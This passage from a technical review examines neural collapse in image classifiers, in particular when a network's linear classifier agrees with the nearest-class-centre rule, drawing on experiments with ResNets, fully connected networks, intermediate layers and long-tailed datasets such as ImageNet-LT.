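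An optimiser that rescales every entry separately breaks this cancellation. Zhao and colleagues analysed an extreme version that keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, with the features fixed at a simplex. In each entry, one class's update then has one sign and the other C − 1 have the opposite sign. With AdamW-style weight decay of strength λ, each entry of the sum grows to a size of (C − 2)/λ.

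Self-duality can't hold if the weight vectors have a nonzero sum, because the centred class means sum to zero. But a nonzero sum doesn't affect the nearest-class-centre rule, because subtracting the average weight vector from every weight vector makes the sum zero without changing any prediction. Some of AdamW's apparent misalignment may come from this nonzero sum, and Zhao and colleagues' measure of self-duality can't separate it from misalignment that moves the borders between classes.

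They found that the nearest-class-centre rule holds whenever training accuracy approaches 100%, regardless of the other measures, and left it out of their main results as redundant. Correct classification and moderately tight clusters are enough to make the rule hold on training images, so this finding leaves open whether AdamW networks follow it on unseen images.

### Fully connected networks

In fully connected networks, every unit in a layer takes input from every unit in the previous layer. These networks are less suited to images than convolutional networks, and their results are more mixed.

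*Topological Neural Collapse* (Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto, 2026) reports the clearest agreement between the linear classifier and the nearest-class-centre rule. Its networks had six hidden layers of 4,096 units and were trained for 300 passes through the data, using squared loss and stochastic gradient descent with a weak weight decay of 0.00001. Before training, the classifier and the rule disagreed on about 90% of the training images, as expected from two unrelated choices among ten classes. By the end, they disagreed on fewer than 0.1%, averaged over ten runs on each of MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

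Near-perfect training accuracy doesn't always bring such tight clusters. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* describes a 2026 experiment that trained a fully connected network on MNIST for 600 passes, using cross-entropy and Adam. Training accuracy passed 99% by the twentieth pass. The measure of within-class scatter then stayed between about 0.08 and 0.13 for the rest of training, whereas Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto's fell to 0.004 on the same dataset. The experiment was a single run, and the two measures may be computed differently, so the contrast only suggests that the loss and the optimiser matter.

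In *The Sign Code*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found networks that clearly depart from the rule on unseen images. They trained fully connected networks of many widths and depths on SVHN for 80 passes over the training data. The cosine between the weight vectors and the class-mean directions stayed below 0.4 in most configurations, where self-duality requires 1. Features also varied more within classes than between classes in most configurations. At large widths, the angles between the class means came close to those of a simplex, but the weights still didn't align with the class means.

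The paper's NC4 plots show the accuracy of the nearest-class-centre rule on test images. It peaked at 60% to 70%, while the same networks reached about 80%. The paper does not report how often the rule and the network agree, but these accuracies limit the possible range. If the network is 80% accurate and the rule is 70% accurate, both must be right on at least 50% of test images (80% + 70% − 100%), so they agree on at least 50%. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is right, which must happen on at least 10% of images, so they agree on at most 90%.

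This shows that a network can do well without resembling the rule, but it doesn't refute the 2020 result, because the networks of Göring and colleagues trained for less than a quarter as long, had no convolutional layers, and were far from variability collapse. Göring and colleagues also built a classifier that records only whether each entry of a feature is positive or negative, compares this pattern with those of the training images, and takes a vote among the closest matches. In 540 networks of three types, its accuracy was close to that of the full network. The features evidently separated the classes in a way that one average per class could not capture.

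Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026), in *Flat oceans*, use the name NC4 for another quantity, the share of examples on which the rule disagrees with the correct label. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 128 units on MNIST and measured them at several stages. On training images, the rule's rate of disagreement with the correct labels differs from its rate of disagreement with the network by at most the training error, which is up to 10% at an early stage and at most 0.1% later. The late part of their curves can therefore be used to estimate the agreement rate on training images, but the early part can't. They also found that features became concentrated during training in networks with three common activation functions, but not to a comparable degree in a network with no nonlinearity.

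### Does collapse reach unseen images?

Papyan and colleagues wrote that neural collapse brings better generalisation, meaning better accuracy on unseen inputs. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, disputed this. They argued that the literature had blurred two things, collapse on the training data and collapse on new data. They offered three definitions, each of which describes the limit of endless training on a fixed training set:

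- Train collapse means that all training features of a class converge to one point, with a different point for each class.
- Weak test collapse means that the feature of a new input converges to one of C points, possibly the wrong one.
- Strong test collapse means that the feature of a new input converges to the point of the class that the best possible classifier would choose.

Hui and colleagues require both kinds of test collapse to happen for training sets of every size. This makes the strong kind unattainable, because if it held, one could train a network on ten images and read the best possible classifier off its features. The weak kind would require a network to map a continuous range of images to only C points, where C is the number of classes. Ordinary training is unlikely to do this, but they note that it can be done by adding layers that output a vector with a 1 for the predicted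 class and a 0 for every other class.

To measure collapse, they divided the scatter within classes by the scatter between them:

$$\frac{\text{average of }\|h-\mu_y\|^2}{\text{average of }\|\mu_c-\mu_G\|^2}$$

where y is the class of the input with feature h. For strong test collapse they computed the class means from test images. For weak test collapse they replaced them with the centres of C clusters, which an algorithm found without using the labels.

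A ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 80,000 steps (about 205 passes through the data) had a ratio that fell towards zero for training images. For test images, the ratio levelled off well above zero under both the strong and the weak definition. In the strong test on five datasets with three types of network, test features did not collapse in any case. Even the training ratio stayed noticeably above zero in some cases, including VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and STL10. The listed training settings don't include weight decay, which may partly explain this, given what Zhao and colleagues found.

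Hui and colleagues then varied the size of the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images and trained each network until the loss was about one in a million. With more training images, the test features scattered less, but the training features scattered more. They found the same pattern with VGG11 on FashionMNIST. The network with the most collapsed training features therefore generalised worst. They concede that the training scatter should vanish at every size if training continued indefinitely, so the result depends on when training stopped. It is still relevant in practice because real training is always finite.

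Hui and colleagues and Han and colleagues largely agree on the facts. Han and colleagues saw test scatter shrink slowly and incompletely during training, and described this as collapse that "still visibly occurs". Hui and colleagues use the word "collapse" only for scatter that goes to zero. This difference in definition matters for a claim that test features become points, but much less for the nearest-class-centre rule.

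### Why scattered test features can still obey the rule

Hui and colleagues examined only variability collapse because they considered the other three properties particularly meaningful only if it holds. This seems wrong for the nearest-class-centre rule, because the conditions for agreement concern the weights, biases and class means, not how tightly the features cluster.

When a network's borders are slightly off, its linear classifier and the nearest-class-centre rule disagree only on features that fall between the two sets of borders, and these can be few. Suppose two class means are at −1 and 1 on a line, and the test features of each class follow a bell curve around its mean with a standard deviation of 0.6. The nearest-class-centre border is at 0. If the linear classifier's border is at 0.02, an error of 1% of the distance between the means, the two methods disagree on about 0.3% of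 test features.

These test features are far from collapsed, with a ratio of 0.36 on Hui and colleagues' measure. About 4.8% of them fall on the wrong side of the rule's border, but only about 0.33% fall between the rule's border and the network's, so the two methods agree on about 99.67% of the test images. The classes are about equally common near the halfway point, so each method is right on roughly half of the images where they disagree, and their accuracies are almost identical.

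Tilting the border causes more disagreement. If the features have a second dimension with the same scatter, and the border passes through the halfway point but is tilted by about 6 degrees, the network and the nearest-class-centre rule disagree on about 0.8% of features. Having more classes also creates more borders, and in hard datasets more test features lie close to them. Both effects would make agreement less complete on a dataset like ImageNet than on MNIST.

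Even the training features need not collapse for the weights to come out right. The total covariance Σ_T in the Webb and Lowe formula for squared loss is the sum of Σ_B, the covariance of the class means, and Σ_W, the covariance within classes. Suppose the class means form a simplex and the features scatter equally in every direction, with variance σ². Then Σ_B multiplies every centred mean by the same number s, Σ_W multiplies it by σ², and

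$$w_c=\frac{\mu_c-\mu_G}{C(s+\sigma^2)}$$

The weights are proportional to the centred means for any value of σ². The best biases then correct for the global mean, as in the squared-loss proof, and the two methods agree everywhere. Uneven scatter breaks this agreement. Training that makes the scatter negligible restores it, but making the scatter even is enough.

### What agreement says about generalisation

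Agreement between the network and the rule limits how much their accuracies can differ, but it doesn't guarantee that either is accurate. If they agree on 99% of test images, their accuracies on those images differ by at most one percentage point, whether the network classifies 95% of them correctly or 40%.

A network can agree with the nearest-class-centre rule on every possible input even if its predictions on new images are random. Hui and colleagues' construction for weak test collapse is an example. The network's last feature vector has a 1 for the predicted class and 0 elsewhere. If the network classifies every training image correctly, its class means are exactly those vectors, so the features of any input equal the centre of its predicted class. Good accuracy without agreement is also possible, as in the SVHN networks of Göring and colleagues. Hui and colleagues also discuss networks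 that see each example at most once, as large models trained on internet text often do. These can generalise as well as networks trained to zero error, although they never fit their training data or collapse on it.

In a more controlled test, Zhao and colleagues built an optimiser that mixes Adam's and AdamW's ways of applying weight decay, and varied the mixture while keeping the total decay the same. In a ResNet9 trained on MNIST, increasing the share of Adam-style decay brought the weights and class means steadily closer to neural collapse, while validation accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy has little room to change on MNIST, so the same experiment on a harder dataset would be more informative.

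Papyan and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to expect a benefit. Suppose a new feature equals its class mean plus random noise of the same small size σ in every direction, and suppose no class mean may be longer than 1. The probability of a mistake then shrinks roughly like e^(−β/σ²), where β = d²/8 and d is the distance between the closest two class means. The simplex makes this smallest distance as large as possible, with d² = 2C/(C − 1), so

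$$\beta=\frac{C}{4(C-1)}$$

A linear classifier that uses the class means as weights and has no biases attains this value. When the simplex is centred on the origin, this classifier is the nearest-class-centre rule. For ten classes, β is 0.278, compared with 0.25 for class means at right angles. For a hundred classes, the simplex's β is only about 1% higher than that of class means at right angles.

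The argument explains why this arrangement of means is good if noise on new images is tiny and even, but the test scatter that Hui and colleagues measured is not tiny. The argument also takes the size of the noise as given, so it doesn't explain why collapse on the training images should make new images less noisy. Most of the gain in accuracy would have to come from that reduction in noise.

A later, more modest defence appears in *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training* (Sciandra, Fonio and Esposito, 2026), which summarises a 2025 analysis by Han and others (not the paper on squared loss). The analysis used grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training data, to separate what generalisation requires from what merely helps. By this summary, neural collapse is not necessary for generalisation. Under certain assumptions, though, it can make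 the loss relatively flat around the trained weights, so that small changes to them raise the loss very little, and this flatness may help a network generalise. This possible route from collapse to accuracy depends on the geometry of the training features, not on agreement with the nearest-class-centre rule on test images.

Generalisation can also mean that the features are useful for a new task, and collapse can make them less useful. Hui and colleagues consider sorting ten kinds of image into two broad groups of five. If every image in a group ends up at the same point, no classifier using those features can identify the ten kinds with more than 20% accuracy.

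Their experiments come close to this case. They trained ResNet18 to separate four kinds of object from four kinds of animal in CIFAR-10, saved the network at different stages, and retrained each saved version to recognise all eight kinds. The versions with the most collapsed training features had the lowest accuracy on the new task. A fully connected network trained to tell odd digits from even ones showed the same pattern when retrained on all ten digits. The saved versions also differ in training time, so the experiments can't show that collapse caused the lower accuracy. The digit experiment is small, with 500 images for retraining and 100 for testing, so each test image accounts for one percentage point of accuracy.

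## Agreement in the earlier layers of a network

The nearest-class-centre rule needs only a vector for each input and a mean for each class, so researchers can apply it to the output of any layer. They have done this to find out how early in a network the nearest class mean matches the network's final prediction.

### Testing one layer

Run all the training examples through a trained network and record the vector h^(j) that layer j produces for each one. A convolutional layer outputs a grid of numbers for each of its channels, and these are usually strung together into one long vector. Averaging the vectors by class gives the class means at that layer. Then take each input, find the nearest of these means and compare that class with the prediction of the whole network. The disagreement rate at layer j is the share of inputs for which

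$$\arg\max_c s_c(x)\ \neq\ \arg\min_c\|h^{(j)}(x)-\mu_c^{(j)}\|$$

where s_c(x) is the network's final score for class c. In *Nearest Class-Center Simplification through Intermediate Layers*, Ben-Shaul and Dekel define this rate separately for training and test images.

The conditions on weights and biases don't carry over to an earlier layer, because the network between that layer and the output is generally not linear. In that layer's feature space, the network's borders between classes can bend, while the rule's borders are flat. High agreement at an early layer therefore depends on where the features lie.

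### Where agreement appears

Ben-Shaul and Dekel trained a ResNet18 on each of MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, and a ResNet50 on each of CIFAR-100 and STL10, for 350 passes over the training data with cross-entropy. A ResNet has four groups of layers, followed by average pooling, which averages each channel over all positions in the image, and then the linear classifier. The table gives the disagreement rate on test images at the end of training, in per cent.

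| Dataset | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | After pooling | Network's test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 15.57 | 10.05 | 3.97 | 0.34 | 0.01 | 99.61 |
| FashionMNIST | 26.44 | 21.20 | 16.62 | 9.01 | 0.11 | 93.82 |
| STL10 | 59.84 | 56.96 | 51.36 | 15.32 | 0.40 | 54.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.88 | 40.80 | 25.59 | 10.22 | 0.37 | 80.96 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.62 | 69.76 | 58.56 | 37.82 | 5.23 | 53.31 |

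Disagreement falls at every step on all five datasets, and it starts higher on the harder ones. Ben-Shaul and Dekel suggest using the disagreement rate in the first layers to measure how difficult a dataset is for a given type of network. The number of classes also affects this rate, because two unrelated choices match less often among a hundred classes than among ten.

Pooling has no learned weights, yet on CIFAR-10 it reduces disagreement between the nearest-class-centre rule and the network from 10.22% to 0.37%. This is probably because photographs of the same kind of object in different parts of the frame produce different grids but similar averages. Pooling and the linear classifier together are a linear function of group 4's output, so the network's borders between classes are already flat there. The rule disagrees with the network at group 4 because it also counts differences in position,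 which pooling averages away.

Training beyond zero error reduces disagreement mostly in the last layers. On CIFAR-100, disagreement after pooling fell from 18.76% when training accuracy passed 99.5% to 5.23% at the end of training, while disagreement after group 1 fell only from 77.19% to 76.62%. Ben-Shaul and Dekel conjecture that disagreement falls at every layer during this phase, but it rose slightly in five of the 25 combinations of dataset and stage. The largest rise was after group 4 on CIFAR-10, from 9.17% to 10.22%.

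*Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, by Parker and colleagues, covers more kinds of network, but only on training images. They trained VGG11, ResNet18 and fully connected networks with six hidden layers on five datasets, using squared loss. In most cases disagreement fell roughly in a straight line over the earlier layers and then levelled off. It reached zero well before the end of the network on MNIST and SVHN, but only in the final layers on CIFAR-100. The scatter within classes levelled off sooner than the disagreement. Parker and colleagues attribute this to the class means, which kept moving apart in the deeper layers.

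The choice of activation function, the nonlinear step applied to each unit's output, made little difference in their experiments. They compared ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, with Tanh and LeakyReLU. In the *Flat oceans* experiments, however, the strength of collapse and how it later developed depended on both the activation function and the layer.

Rangamani, Lindegaard and colleagues (2023), in *Feature learning in deep classifiers through Intermediate Neural Collapse*, looked for a layer from which all four parts of neural collapse hold. They trained fully connected networks with ten hidden layers, convolutional networks with 20, and ResNets, on four datasets with squared loss. They counted a layer as collapsed when scatter within classes was less than about 20% of the total variance, which is a much weaker requirement than scatter going to zero. Once one layer met this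 threshold, all later layers did too, and in those layers the nearest-class-centre rule was about as accurate as the network. The class means came close to a simplex only in the deepest layers.

The earlier layers did not always collapse, however. After 600 passes through the training data, two of their convolutional networks, one trained on CIFAR-10 and one on FashionMNIST, still had high scatter in every layer but the last, and the class means at intermediate layers did not separate the training images.

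Recent work mostly confirms the trend with depth. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto followed the six-layer design of Parker and colleagues and found that scatter fell with depth and, at every layer, with further training. On CIFAR-100, Parker and colleagues had seen no significant fall in scatter during training, but in Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto's networks it dropped from 48.1 to 0.0013 at the last hidden layer.

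In vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, the change seems to come late. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers*, measured a pretrained model layer by layer on ImageNet and found that scatter and simplex geometry improved sharply only in the final layers. The paper's NC4 is a decision margin, so it does not measure how often the nearest-class-centre rule agrees with the network.

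### The smallest depth that separates the training data

*On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks* (Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul, 2022) turned these observations into a measure, the ε-effective depth of a trained network. This is the first layer at which the nearest-class-centre rule mislabels at most a share ε of the training examples, or the full depth if no layer qualifies. The measure counts errors against the labels, but when the network has fitted its training data, this is almost the same as counting disagreements with the network.

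Galanti and colleagues trained convolutional networks of different depths on CIFAR-10 for 500 passes over the training data. In every network with at least eight hidden layers, the nearest-class-centre rule classified nearly 100% of training images correctly from the eighth layer up. Adding layers hardly moved the point where collapse began, so deeper networks had more collapsed layers at the end. They call this the minimal depth hypothesis. The exact layer depends on the tolerance, ε. With ε at 2%, the sixth layer of a ten-layer network already qualified, which they record as an effective depth of 5 because their count is one less than the layer's position.

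A second quantity, the minimal depth, is the smallest depth at which a given type of network could, with some setting of its weights, let the rule separate a given dataset. Galanti and colleagues use the two depths to bound the error on unseen images. Roughly, suppose that a network trained on half the data mislabels a share p of the other half. If we relabel that other half with the network's own predictions, the network fits both halves, including the wrong labels. If fitting that many random labels would take more depth than the network effectively uses, it can't be making that many mistakes.

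The argument assumes that mistakes are spread evenly over images and wrong classes, which Galanti and colleagues admit may not hold in practice. It also requires a guess for p. For ten-layer networks, the estimated bound was 10% on MNIST, where the true test error was 0.75%, and 20% on FashionMNIST, where it was about 10%. For a 16-layer network on CIFAR-10, the bound was 66% and the error was about 27%. These bounds are loose, but the older bounds in their comparison all exceeded 3,900, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. On MNIST, lowering the guess for p to 5% also raised the new bound above 1.

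### Wrong and random labels

Galanti and colleagues also replaced some training labels with random ones. The networks still fitted the labels, and the rule still separated the training images at the last hidden layer, so agreement there doesn't show whether a network learned real classes or memorised noise. Agreement in the earlier layers did differ. In a ten-layer network on MNIST with ε at 1%, the effective depth was 5 with clean labels and 10 when 2% of the labels were corrupted.

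Part of that jump comes from how the measure is defined. A layer that places every image nearest the mean of its true class will miss almost all of the corrupted labels, which make up close to 2% of the data and so exceed the 1% tolerance. The jump is therefore consistent with a network that sorts images by their true class until near the end and learns the wrong labels only there. It doesn't mean that layers 5 to 9 cluster badly. Galanti and colleagues found that the rule at intermediate layers tends to withstand corrupted labels better than the network does.

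A network can also fit the wrong labels in earlier layers. In a wider ten-layer network on CIFAR-10, corrupting 10% or 25% of the labels moved the effective depth only from 5 to 6, with ε at 2%. To meet that tolerance, a layer in the middle of the network must already have put most of the mislabelled images nearest the mean of their wrong class. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) measured this directly on CIFAR-10, with 20%, 50% and 80% of labels corrupted, by comparing each mislabelled image's distances to the prototypes (representative points) of its wrong class and its true class. By the last of the network's four stages, nearly all of these images were closer to the prototype of their wrong class.

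When an earlier layer disagrees with the output, the earlier layer may be right. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained several networks on partly shuffled labels and applied simple classifiers to each layer. Their main classifier takes the subspace spanned by each class's training features and picks the class whose subspace makes the smallest angle with the new feature vector. Even when they fitted it with the shuffled labels, it was clearly more accurate on true test labels than the network itself for at least one layer, with one exception. For a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, it reached up to 2.2 times the network's accuracy. They also compared five alternatives, including the nearest-class-centre rule, and many performed similarly.

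Data augmentation also seems to push memorisation towards the output. Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) found in *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* that when networks were trained with augmentation on entirely random labels, only the very last layers memorised the labels. Features from the earlier layers still worked well for classifying new images by their nearest neighbours.

### What the later layers still do

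Agreement between the rule and the output at layer 8 and every later layer does not by itself show that the network's prediction is settled by layer 8. If it were, interpretability researchers could look for the reasons behind the prediction in the first eight layers.

A linear classifier can usually separate the classes at an earlier layer than the nearest-class-centre rule can. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) trained a linear classifier, or probe, on the output of each layer and reports that classes become steadily easier to separate with depth. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, found that this improvement largely stops before the final layers. In a VGG19 trained on CIFAR-10, a probe on the seventh of 19 layers already reached 98% of the network's final accuracy. A ResNet34 needed 29 of its 34 layers to reach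 that level. They call the remaining layers the tunnel. In the VGG19's tunnel, each class's features contracted and the class centres moved apart, which are the changes that make the nearest-class-centre rule work. In fully connected networks, extra depth lengthened only the tunnel, as the minimal depth hypothesis would suggest.

The tunnel adds little accuracy, but the network still depends on it. When Masarczyk and colleagues reset its weights to their values before training, performance dropped significantly. Rangamani and colleagues fixed layers 7 to 10 of a fully connected network as simplex-shaped matrices and trained only the layers below, which did not reduce accuracy on MNIST and FashionMNIST. Accuracy fell when they also fixed layers 2 to 6. The two experiments are compatible because the lower layers in the second could adapt to the fixed layers during training, while those in the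 first had already adapted to the weights that were reset. So the late layers may not need to learn anything, but the early layers' output has to suit them.

Compression makes features less useful for other tasks. Masarczyk and colleagues trained probes to recognise ten CIFAR-100 classes from the features of CIFAR-10 networks, and the probes were usually most accurate at the last layer before the tunnel.

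Ben-Shaul and Dekel propose stopping the computation at the layer where agreement sets in and outputting the nearest class. By their figures, stopping after group 3 on CIFAR-10 would change about a quarter of the test predictions, and stopping after group 4 about a tenth. They also tried to make agreement appear earlier by adding a training penalty that pulls features towards their class means in chosen layers. This lowered disagreement in almost all layers and raised final test accuracy on the five image datasets by 0.06 to 2.54 percentage points. However, they tuned the penalty on the test set, so the gains are probably overstated.

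More depth does not necessarily bring more collapse. In *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026) analysed a deep version of the unconstrained features model, with several linear layers and no weight decay. They found that depth favours arrangements that occupy fewer dimensions than the simplex. These arrangements can still keep the classes well apart, so the finding is stronger evidence against the prediction of simplex geometry than against the nearest-class-centre rule.

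### Agreement without distances

High agreement at a layer doesn't show that the rest of the network uses distances to the class means. Suppose a layer has two units, and the training features are close to (3, 3) for class 1 and (−3, −3) for class 2. The later layers use only the first unit and pick class 1 when it is positive. The nearest-class-centre rule agrees with this network on every training example. But for the feature (1, −2), the network picks class 1, while the rule picks class 2 because the distances to the two means are 5.4 and 4.1. The two disagree because the distances also depend on the second unit, which doesn't affect the network's output.

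Rescaling a layer's units can also change which class mean is nearest to a feature without changing the network's predictions. For example, if the class means at some layer are (2, 0) and (0, 2), the feature (1.5, 1.2) is closer to the first. Multiplying the second unit's output by ten and dividing the next layer's weights on it by ten leaves every prediction the same. The means become (2, 0) and (0, 20), and the feature becomes (1.5, 12), which is closer to the second mean. Weight decay and normalisation layers discourage such uneven scales in practice, but the agreement rate at a layer still partly depends on how the network scales its units.

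The agreement rates above compare two sets of predictions, so they can't show whether the network uses distances to the class centres or something correlated with them. A direct test would move an image's feature at layer j across the rule's decision boundary, in a direction in which training features vary, and check whether the network's prediction also changes.

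## Experiments with unequal classes: class means against the trained classifier

Theory predicts that when some classes have far more training examples than others, the linear classifier and the nearest-class-centre rule place the boundaries between classes differently. The best evidence on what happens in practice comes from long-tailed recognition, the study of datasets in which a few classes have many images and most have few. Researchers in this field, who usually want a network that recognises every class equally well, have often compared the accuracy of class means with that of the trained classifier. They don't count how often the two agree, so their results only put limits on the agreement rate.

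### One set of features, five classifiers

In the main comparison, *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019) trained a network in the usual way on unequal classes, froze every layer except the last, and tried several ways of turning the frozen features into predictions. Any difference in accuracy between these methods therefore comes from the last step.

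The experiments used three datasets. ImageNet-LT keeps between 5 and 1,280 images of each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and Places-LT has between 5 and 4,980 images of each of 365 kinds of scene. iNaturalist 2018 contains photographs of 8,142 species and is naturally unbalanced. The test sets are balanced. Many-shot classes have more than 100 training images, medium-shot classes 20 to 100, and few-shot classes fewer than 20.

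The five classifiers were:

- the joint classifier, which is the linear classifier that the network learned along with its features
- class means, which pick the class whose average training feature is closest in direction
- a retrained linear classifier, which starts from scratch on the frozen features and sees every class equally often
- τ-normalisation, which keeps the direction of each joint weight vector but divides it by a power of its length, giving w_c/‖w_c‖^τ
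- learned scaling, which also keeps the directions but learns one scaling factor per class, again from class-balanced samples

The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The iNaturalist network trained for 200 passes through the data.

| Dataset and network | Classifier | Many | Medium | Few | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT, ResNeXt-50 | Joint | 65.9 | 37.5 | 7.7 | 44.4 |
| | Class means | 56.6 | 45.3 | 28.1 | 47.3 |
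| | Retrained | 61.8 | 46.2 | 27.4 | 49.6 |
| | τ-normalised | 59.1 | 46.9 | 30.7 | 49.4 |
| | Learned scaling | 60.2 | 47.2 | 30.3 | 49.9 |
| Places-LT, ResNet-152 | Joint | 45.7 | 27.3 | 8.2 | 30.2 |
| | Class means | 40.4 | 37.1 | 27.3 | 36.4 |
| | Retrained | 42.0 | 37.6 | 24.9 | 36.7 |
| | τ-normalised | 37.8 | 40.7 | 31.8 | 37.9 |
| | Learned scaling | 40.6 | 39.1 | 28.6 | 37.6 |
| iNaturalist, ResNet-50 | Joint | 75.7 | 66.9 | 61.7 | 65.8 |
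| | Class means | 61.0 | 63.5 | 63.3 | 63.1 |
| | Retrained | 73.2 | 68.8 | 66.1 | 68.2 |
| | τ-normalised | 71.1 | 68.9 | 69.3 | 69.3 |
| | Learned scaling | 71.0 | 69.8 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

(Kang and colleagues also give 67.6% for the retrained classifier's overall accuracy on iNaturalist. The 68.2% here is the figure that fits the group accuracies.)

On ImageNet-LT, the nearest-class-mean rule more than tripled the trained classifier's accuracy on few-shot classes but lost 9.3 points on many-shot ones. The overall gain was only 2.9 points, but judging by the accuracy gaps in each group, the two classifiers disagreed on at least 9.3% of many-shot images, 7.8% of medium-shot images and 20.4% of few-shot images. In networks trained on balanced data, the two classifiers agreed almost fully on most datasets.

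Class means never had the best overall accuracy of the five classifiers, and on iNaturalist they had the worst. With a small network, ResNet-10, on ImageNet-LT, they did only slightly better than the joint classifier (35.5% against 34.8%), while the retrained classifier reached 41.8%.

Kang and colleagues compared features with class means by angle, or by Euclidean distance after rescaling the means to length 1. Both methods choose the same class, but the plain nearest-class-centre rule can choose differently when the means have unequal lengths. With means (2, 0) and (0, 1), the feature (1, 0.9) is closer in angle to the first mean but closer in distance to the second (1.00 against 1.35). The table therefore compares the joint classifier with a rule that uses only the directions of the class means, and doesn't test the plain rule.

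### Weight lengths and biases

In the joint classifier, the length of a weight vector rose with the number of training images in its class. After class-balanced retraining, the weight vectors were almost equal in length, though those of the few-shot classes were slightly longer.

A long weight vector enlarges its class's region, because the score w_c·h is the length of w_c times the length of h times the cosine of the angle between them. In the earlier example with weights (2, 0) and (0, 1), the feature (0.6, 1) scores 1.2 for class 1 and 1 for class 2, so it is assigned to class 1. τ-normalisation with τ = 0.5 shortens the first weight vector to (1.41, 0). The scores become 0.85 and 1, and the feature is assigned to class 2.

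Xie, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Collapse Inspired Attraction-Repulsion-Balanced Loss for Imbalanced Learning*, trace the lengths of the weight vectors to the gradient of cross-entropy. Each training example of class c pulls w_c towards its own feature, and each example of another class pushes w_c away from its feature. A rare class has few examples to pull its weight vector outwards, and the pushes come mostly from the frequent classes. The frequent classes push all the rare weight vectors in much the same direction, which also accounts for minority collapse.

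Kang and colleagues dropped the biases from their rescaled classifiers because the biases had a negligible effect on scores and predictions. Changing only the lengths of the weight vectors raised few-shot accuracy on ImageNet-LT from 7.7% to 30.7%, more than class means achieved. In these networks, unequal weight lengths caused most of the joint classifier's low accuracy on rare classes.

The data only partly support the conclusion that unequal lengths also cause most of the disagreement with the nearest-class-centre rule. The rescaled classifier and the class means have similar few-shot accuracy, but they may classify different images correctly. If τ were 1, every weight vector would have length 1, and the classifier would differ from the class-means classifier only in direction. The best values of τ were 0.7 on ImageNet-LT, 0.8 on Places-LT and 0.3 on iNaturalist, so both lengths and directions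 still differ in the reported results.

Negligible biases can also cause disagreement with the plain rule, which needs unequal biases when the class means differ in length.

### Uneven class means and learned centres

In *Learning Prototype Classifiers for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Sharma, Xian and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR100-LT, a version of CIFAR-100 in which the largest class has 500 images and the smallest 5. The lengths of the weight vectors again tracked class size. The lengths of the class means were also "far from balanced", but they didn't track class size.

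Sharma and colleagues then tested whether other centres work better than the class means. They froze the features, placed one movable point (a prototype) at each class mean, and trained the prototypes for a single pass through class-balanced data. A new image goes to the class of the nearest prototype, so the borders still form Voronoi cells, but around learned centres. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR100-LT in per cent.

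| Classifier | Many | Medium | Few | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 76.1 | 46.1 | 11.3 | 46.1 |
| Class means | 76.5 | 50.4 | 14.1 | 48.7 |
| Learned prototypes | 74.0 | 55.2 | 24.5 | 52.6 |
| Learned prototypes with two additions | 70.2 | 55.9 | 33.9 | 53.4 |

The two additions are logit adjustment during training, which penalises mistakes on rare classes more heavily, and a learned scale for each feature entry, which makes a large difference in a noisy entry count for less. The scales alone raised few-shot accuracy from 24.5% to 28.6% but lowered many-shot accuracy from 74.0% to 70.8%. This fits the earlier point that distances to class means treat every direction alike, even when the features vary more in some directions than in others.

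On ImageNet-LT, the full method, which uses learned centres, reached 54.9% accuracy against 50.1% for class means. It was more accurate in all three class groups, including the few-shot group, where it reached 42.7% against 27.6%. In the few-shot learning experiments of Ma and colleagues, replacing learned centres with class means lowered accuracy by at most about one point, so the position of the centres seems to matter more when classes are unequal.

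On iNaturalist, class means were less accurate than plain cross-entropy at equal training times. Sharma and colleagues' table shows the reverse, with 63.1% for class means and 61.7% for cross-entropy, but these figures match the ones Kang and colleagues got after 200 passes for class means and 90 for cross-entropy.

The learned prototypes had much more even lengths than the class means. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the distance score. Lengthening a prototype lengthens the weight vector but also makes the implied bias −½‖c‖² more negative, so a frequent class gains less from a long prototype. Balanced sampling may explain the evenness just as well, since the ordinary linear classifier that Kang and colleagues retrained on balanced samples also had nearly equal weight lengths.

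### What a balanced test rewards

Class means ignore how common each class is. *Bypassing Logits Bias in Online Class-Incremental Learning with a Generative Framework* (2022) makes this exact. The nearest-class-centre rule is the best possible guess if features scatter around each class mean in a round bell curve of the same size and all classes are equally common. If class c instead makes up a share π_c of the inputs, the best guess is the class with the largest

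$$-\tfrac12\|h-\mu_c\|^2+\log\pi_c$$

Under this model, class frequency should affect a classifier's biases, which shift the borders between classes without tilting them. In the networks of Kang and colleagues, it affected the lengths of the weight vectors instead, which tilted the borders.

Whether a classifier should allow for class frequency depends on the mix of classes in the test set. Sharma and colleagues count 77% of the ImageNet-LT training images in many-shot classes and 1.4% in few-shot classes. If the test images had the same mix, the ResNeXt-50's accuracy would be roughly 59% with the joint classifier and 54% with class means, estimated by weighting its accuracy on each group by that group's share of the images. This reverses the ranking on the balanced test, because the joint classifier is fitted to the training mix. The estimate is crude, since accuracy also varies with class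 size within each group, but the margin is wide.

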